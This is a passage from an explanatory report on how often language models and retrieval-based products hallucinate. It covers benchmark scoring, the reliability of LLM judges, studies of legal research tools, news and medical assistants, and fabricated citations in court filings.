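Because the formula leaves out correct answers, a lower rate mainly shows that a model abstains more often instead of guessing. The lowest rate in an April 2026 listing by Artificial Analysis was 17%, and later in the year Argon reached 4%. The questions changed in between, but removing ones that most models answered correctly should not affect this rate much, so most of that improvement came from guessing less. The highest accuracy also rose, from 57% to 68% on a harder set of questions, so models learned more facts as well.

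Search cannot explain any of this, because the models couldn't search. The most likely cause is training, and developers' incentives have certainly improved. Unlike the tests that Kalai and colleagues criticized, AA-Omniscience takes away a point for each wrong answer, so guessing raises a model's expected score only when it is more than 50% confident. Artificial Analysis also includes the test in its overall Intelligence Index, so developers who want a high ranking have a reason to do well on it.

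Models still have trouble abstaining on obscure facts. In a separate experiment with 350 short questions, Fan and colleagues found that models often declined to answer when asked about artworks and papers that did not exist, but were more likely to make something up about real, little-known ones. The researchers' explanation is that a model has no information about an invented painting but may have a little about an obscure one, which makes it more likely to guess.

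Huang's 2024 rule allowed a system to decline to answer only as a last resort, after it had done its research. A model that declines without searching reduces hallucinations in a different way. Searching and declining work well together, though, and the routers that Huang praised in 2026 depend on both. If a router searched only when the model would otherwise have declined or given a partial answer, it would look up about 37% of these questions for Carbon and let wrong answers through on about 5%. For Fable 5.1, it would look up about 10% and let wrong answers through on 22%. These shares would be lower in ordinary use because the questions are deliberately hard, but search clearly works much better with a model that guesses less.

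### How much depends on the judge

Nearly all of these tests use one language model to grade another, because human graders are slow and expensive. Two postgraduates needed about ten hours to check some 120 claims for HalluHard. Changing the grader can change the scores even if the tested models stay the same. Artificial Analysis (2026) upgraded its graders on 6 August and reported slightly higher scores on its Intelligence Index, with the rankings largely unchanged.

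HalluHard's judge agreed with the two postgraduates on 87.9% of decisions about whether a source supported a claim. The postgraduates agreed with each other on 92.5%, so the judge was not much worse than a person. Still, a measured rate of 30% could mean a true rate as low as about 18%, if every disagreement were a false alarm, or as high as about 42%, if every disagreement were a missed error. Comparisons are safer than absolute rates, since a judge that is too strict will probably be too strict whether search is on or off. Opus 4.5's 30-point improvement is hard to explain by judge error, but differences of two or three points between models mean little.

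Other judges are much less reliable. Mulakkayala and colleagues took 916 RAGTruth answers that an automatic detector had flagged and tried to repair them. One model checked each claim against the source document, and another rewrote the claims that seemed unsupported. If a rewrite failed the checks, the system tried a sentence from the source, and deleted the claim if that failed too. Three models from 2024 then judged whether each answer contained a hallucination.

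| Judge | Hallucinated before repair | Hallucinated after repair | Fall, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 93.6% | 65.2% | 28.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 91.4% | 70.5% | 20.9 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 99.2% | 97.7% | 1.5 |

The repaired answers were identical in all three rows, so the reduction in hallucinations that a company reports could depend on which judge it uses. The reduction was large when Qwen was the judge and very small when Gemma was. Human annotators found unsupported passages in 80.8% of the original answers, a lower share than any of the judges found. Of the 176 answers that the annotators considered clean, Qwen labeled 74% as hallucinated and Gemma labeled 98%.

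The checking model had a similar weakness. It caught 86% of the claims people had marked as unsupported, but people had accepted 60% of the claims it flagged, so the system edited 83.5% of the clean answers. This is a poor version of the tool Ernest Davis said a reliable system would need. A newer model might do much better, but a system that checks every answer against its sources must raise few false alarms as well as catch most errors.

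Deleting every suspicious claim reduced hallucination the most in all three judges' ratings. In Qwen's ratings, deletion reduced it by 39 points, compared with 28 for rewriting. Deletion also removed more than a third of the text, while rewriting removed about a fifth. Mulakkayala and colleagues did not test whether the shorter answers were still useful.

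## How often do products built on retrieval still get things wrong?

When Huang spoke to reporters in March 2024, companies were already selling products that looked things up before answering. In late 2023, LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which dominate US legal research, each released an AI assistant that searched the company's own legal database. Both companies went further in their promises than Huang did. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and a Thomson Reuters executive said that retrieval reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero".

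Huang's rule should work unusually well for these products. They search court decisions, statutes and guides written by lawyers, so they are much less likely to return an unreliable page than a search of the open web.

### Legal research tools in 2024

In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested the promises with 202 questions. They registered the questions publicly on 22 March 2024, three days after Huang's press conference, so that they could not choose questions based on which ones the products failed. Eighty were general legal questions, some from bar exam preparation; 70 concerned law that varies by place or had changed over time; 30 asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion; and 22 contained a false premise.

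The researchers tested LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI in March and April 2024. In late May they added AI-Assisted Research, the main AI tool on Thomson Reuters' Westlaw platform. They also put the questions to an April 2024 version of GPT-4 without retrieval.

Graders with legal expertise marked every answer by hand. An answer counted as hallucinated if it contained any false information or cited a source that did not support what it said. Refusals and correct answers without citations counted as incomplete. Another grader independently marked 48 of the answers and agreed with the original grade 85.4% of the time. The table gives shares of all answers.

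| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% |

All three products hallucinated less often than GPT-4, which supports the modest reading of Huang's claim. But the comparison probably overstates the benefit of retrieval a little, because the researchers told GPT-4 not to hedge "unless absolutely necessary", which discourages a model from declining to answer.

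Ask Practical Law AI's hallucination rate was also kept down largely by its failure to give full answers. Excluding incomplete answers, about 21% of Lexis+ AI's answers were hallucinated, compared with 44% of Westlaw's and nearly half of Ask Practical Law AI's. Magesh and colleagues found that when the two Thomson Reuters products did respond, their answers were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's.

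Most of the errors they describe involve real cases. Westlaw's tool stated that a federal policy on broadcast swearing was arbitrary and capricious, although the Supreme Court had found the opposite. In a case about the online game Second Life, it presented the defendant's announcement as the court's ruling. Lexis+ AI described a rule allowing certain car searches without a warrant and cited *People v. Lopez*, the case that overturned the rule.

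Anyone who looks up an invented case will discover that it doesn't exist. *People v. Lopez* is a real case on the right subject, so a lawyer has to read the opinion to find out that it says the reverse.

### The vendors' objections

The first version of the study, released in May 2024, did not include Westlaw's main tool. Thomson Reuters complained that the researchers had used Ask Practical Law AI, which searches how-to guides and templates, for a job it was not meant to do. Daniel Ho, one of the researchers, replied that the company had turned down three requests for access to the Westlaw tool, according to LawNext's *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024).

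Thomson Reuters then gave the researchers access to the tool it had said was right for the work. That tool was about twice as accurate as Ask Practical Law AI but hallucinated nearly twice as often. It attempted more of the questions, and its answers averaged 350 words rather than 175, which gave it more chances to make mistakes.

Artificial Lawyer's *Thomson Reuters Contradicts Stanford GenAI Study* (2024) reports the company's response that its own tests showed about 90% accuracy "based on how our customers use it". Stanford counted incomplete answers as failures, which explains some of the gap between 90% and 42%, but counting them all as successes would raise its figure only to 67%. Customers may well ask easier questions than Stanford's. The false-premise questions don't explain the low score, because the products were most accurate on those.

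LexisNexis objected to the definition of hallucination, because it had promised only that linked citations would lead to real documents. Magesh and colleagues answered that under LexisNexis's definition, a tool could link to *Brown v. Board of Education* in response to every question and still be "hallucination-free". *How Harmful Are Errors in AI Research Results?* (Dahn, 2024), a post by Westlaw's head of product management, proposed talking about "errors" instead, since many people use "hallucination" only for fabrications. That term might be clearer, but using it would not make wrong answers less harmful to the lawyers who rely on them.

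The vendors' best argument is that their products have changed. LexisNexis released a new version of its tool in late April 2024, after the researchers had tested the old one. It introduced another assistant, Protégé, in January 2025, and Thomson Reuters followed with a new CoCounsel that August, according to LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?*. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) still gave 17–33% as the current rate at which such systems hallucinate. Those figures are a baseline from early 2024 and a poor estimate for late 2026.

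There is less evidence about newer products. *Evaluating AI in Legal Operations* compared Lexis+ AI with ChatGPT-4, Copilot, DeepSeek and Llama 3. Lexis+ AI did best, but all five hallucinated. beSpacific's *"Hallucinations" by West and Lexis AI?* (2026) notes that in April 2026 a federal appeals court found errors in a brief that a lawyer had prepared with CoCounsel. One brief shows that a newer tool can still be involved in a serious mistake, but not how often this happens.

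### What happens when people use the tools

In *AI-Powered Lawyering*, Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026) tested finished legal work, because lawyers don't usually give clients an AI tool's first answer. In their randomized trial, which they first released in March 2025, upper-level law students completed six legal tasks with one of two AI tools or with no AI. The tools were Vincent AI, a legal product built on retrieval, and o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. The trial had 137 students, according to *Is AI Accurate Enough for Legal Work?* by Clio, which now sells Vincent.

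Both o1-preview and Vincent significantly improved the quality of the work. They also raised productivity in five of the six tasks, with statistically significant gains of 50% to 130%. The researchers credited o1-preview with deeper analysis but reported that only Vincent avoided introducing more hallucinations.

This result is more favorable to Huang's claim than the Stanford study's. The two are compatible because Magesh and colleagues graded what the products wrote, while Schwarcz and colleagues graded what students submitted after they had a chance to notice and correct mistakes. The trial also had a group without AI, so it compared the tools with ordinary human work, which for many tasks is a more useful standard than perfection.

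This result doesn't establish the strongest version of Huang's claim, because the students could still check Vincent's answers. Schwarcz and colleagues suggested that combining legal retrieval with a reasoning model could work better than using either alone. Huang was recommending much the same combination by 2026.

### AI assistants and the news

News is harder for retrieval than settled law because the facts may change between searches. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, organized a test with the BBC. The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (October 2025) reports that 22 broadcasters in 18 countries asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity about current affairs in 14 languages. Professional journalists judged more than 3,000 answers, according to Security Management's *With AI News Summaries, Verify Then Trust*.

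The study found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, but not all of these problems were hallucinations. AIB's *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study* lists serious sourcing problems in 31% of answers and major accuracy problems in 20%. The sourcing problems included missing, misleading and incorrect attributions, so an accurate answer could still fail by crediting the wrong outlet. The accuracy problems included outdated information as well as invented details.

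The 31% of answers with serious sourcing problems and the 20% with major accuracy problems add up to more than 45%, so at least 6% of the answers had both. At least 11% had serious sourcing problems without a major accuracy problem. The 20% figure is a much better estimate than 45% of how often the assistants got the news badly wrong, although it is still very high for a news service.

Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, which raised the average considerably. The EBU attributed Gemini's problems largely to poor sourcing. If each assistant answered the same number of questions, the other three averaged about 35%. The broadcasters noted some improvement since a BBC study earlier in 2025.

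The journalists had some stake in the results, because AI assistants compete with their employers for readers and use their reporting. DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* says that the EBU and its members were pressing regulators to act and wanted to continue the research on a rolling basis. Repeat tests would be valuable, because all four companies have since changed their models.

Two September 2026 audits of Perplexity's citations offer more recent but narrower evidence. The AI Downside's *Perplexity Cites Its Sources. Two Audits Say the Sources Don't Check Out* (2026) reports that Haus Research checked 1,826 citations attached to factual claims about 210 technology companies. In 34.7% of them, the cited page would not open or contained none of the figures Perplexity cited it for. A page that fails to open may still support the claim, so 34.7% is the rate of failed checks, not of false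 statements.

The other audit, by Trellner Research, found a network of three linked websites with 215,128 machine-generated pages recommending software. The network had become the third-largest source for Perplexity's product recommendations. As more people ask AI systems what to buy, companies have more reason to publish pages for those systems to find.

### Medical answers

Suppose a parent asks how much of a painkiller to give a toddler, and the assistant answers with a dose and a link. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, a 2026 paper on health misinformation, separates three things the parent needs to know: whether the source exists, whether it supports the dose, and whether it suits the situation. The link might lead to a real page that states the dose, but for adults. Citations as usually displayed often show only whether the source exists, and even that not always reliably.

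In 2025, Wu and colleagues used SourceCheckup to test whether the sources that models cite support their medical statements. According to *When fluency outpaces provenance*, they found that working links did not guarantee fully supported answers, even from models with retrieval.

*Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* (2026) notes that retrieval can improve medical answers, but they may still contain false statements. It proposes splitting each answer into individual claims and checking them one by one. Yesil Science's *AI models fail at medical citations* (2026) reports that even the most advanced models often cite the wrong medical papers. HalluHard provides stronger evidence, because leading models still made many unsupported claims on its medical questions when they had search.

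### Invented citations in court

The most visible hallucinations are the ones that judges find in court filings. Damien Charlotin, who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, has collected these cases since April 2025 and had 2,334 by 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). A separate British tracker had reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases by October 2026 (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

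Charlotin's quarterly count fell during 2026, from 462 to 435 to 376, with 117 so far in the fourth quarter. He mostly credits better models and tools, and he thinks the total is small, all things considered. But some of the fall may disappear as he adds older cases to his database. It held 1,455 cases on 17 May and grew by 879 over the next six months. The quarterly counts imply only about 700 new cases in that period, so the rest were probably older ones.

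Even a complete list of these decisions would not give a hallucination rate. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* generally includes a case only when a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, so it omits cases where nobody noticed the error or the judge never mentioned it. The number of filings prepared with AI is also unknown.

Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* divides about 40 million American cases filed since January 2023 by the 955 with documented AI hallucinations, and gets a rough rate of one in 41,000. But most of those 40 million cases may have involved no AI. If people used AI in 1% of them, the rate among those cases would be about one in 410.

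AI use is probably much more common than that now. Stanford HAI describes research by Ho that found signs of it in more than a third of the civil lawsuits, excluding debt collection, filed in two California counties in 2026. If AI use is growing while the number of documented cases falls, caught errors are becoming rarer per filing. That is encouraging, although the reason could be that lawyers are more careful, not that the tools have improved.

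The count is even less informative about retrieval, because the database often lists the tool as unidentified. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the best-known case, lawyers used ChatGPT in 2023, when it normally answered from memory, and their filing included at least six decisions that did not exist. Digital Journal's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports that the people caught had most often used chatbots, but by 2026 many chatbots could search the web.

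Some of the cases seem to involve search. In November 2026 the *Guardian* reported that a senior British prosecutor had cited an imaginary precedent in the High Court, and that it understood the reference came from an AI response during an internet search (quoted in guestposter, 2026, *AI 'hallucinations' in court?*). If that is right, a lawyer's search supplied the invented case.

### Whether anyone checks

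Citations make errors easier to catch only if someone checks them. The prosecutor could have looked for the judgment in a law report, but people often skip even this simple check. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) examined 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 references from 2025 alone were invented. Journals and preprint moderators caught only a fraction of them.

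The check also has to be independent of the tool. When the court in *Mata* questioned the cases the lawyers had cited, the lawyers submitted purported copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written.

Checking whether a real case supports a statement takes longer, and some tools make it harder. Magesh and colleagues noticed that Westlaw's assistant sometimes repeated a point from an overruled case without citing the case. They suspected that the software was hiding citations to decisions Westlaw had flagged as bad law, which would leave the statements most likely to be wrong without a link.

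Time spent checking the tool's answers reduces the time it saves. Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial* (2024) reports that the law firm Paul Weiss tested one AI product for nearly a year and a half without developing hard metrics, because checking was so involved that it made "any efficiency gains difficult to measure". The students in the trial by Schwarcz and colleagues did work much faster with AI, so these tools can save time.

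How much a user should check depends on the error rate they can accept. Suppose a tool hallucinates in 17% of its answers, as Lexis+ AI did in 2024, and a lawyer checks half of them carefully enough to catch nine errors in ten. About 9% of the answers would still contain a hallucination. Checking every answer with the same care would lower the figure to 1.7%. To bring it below 1%, the lawyer would have to check every answer and catch more than 94% of the errors.
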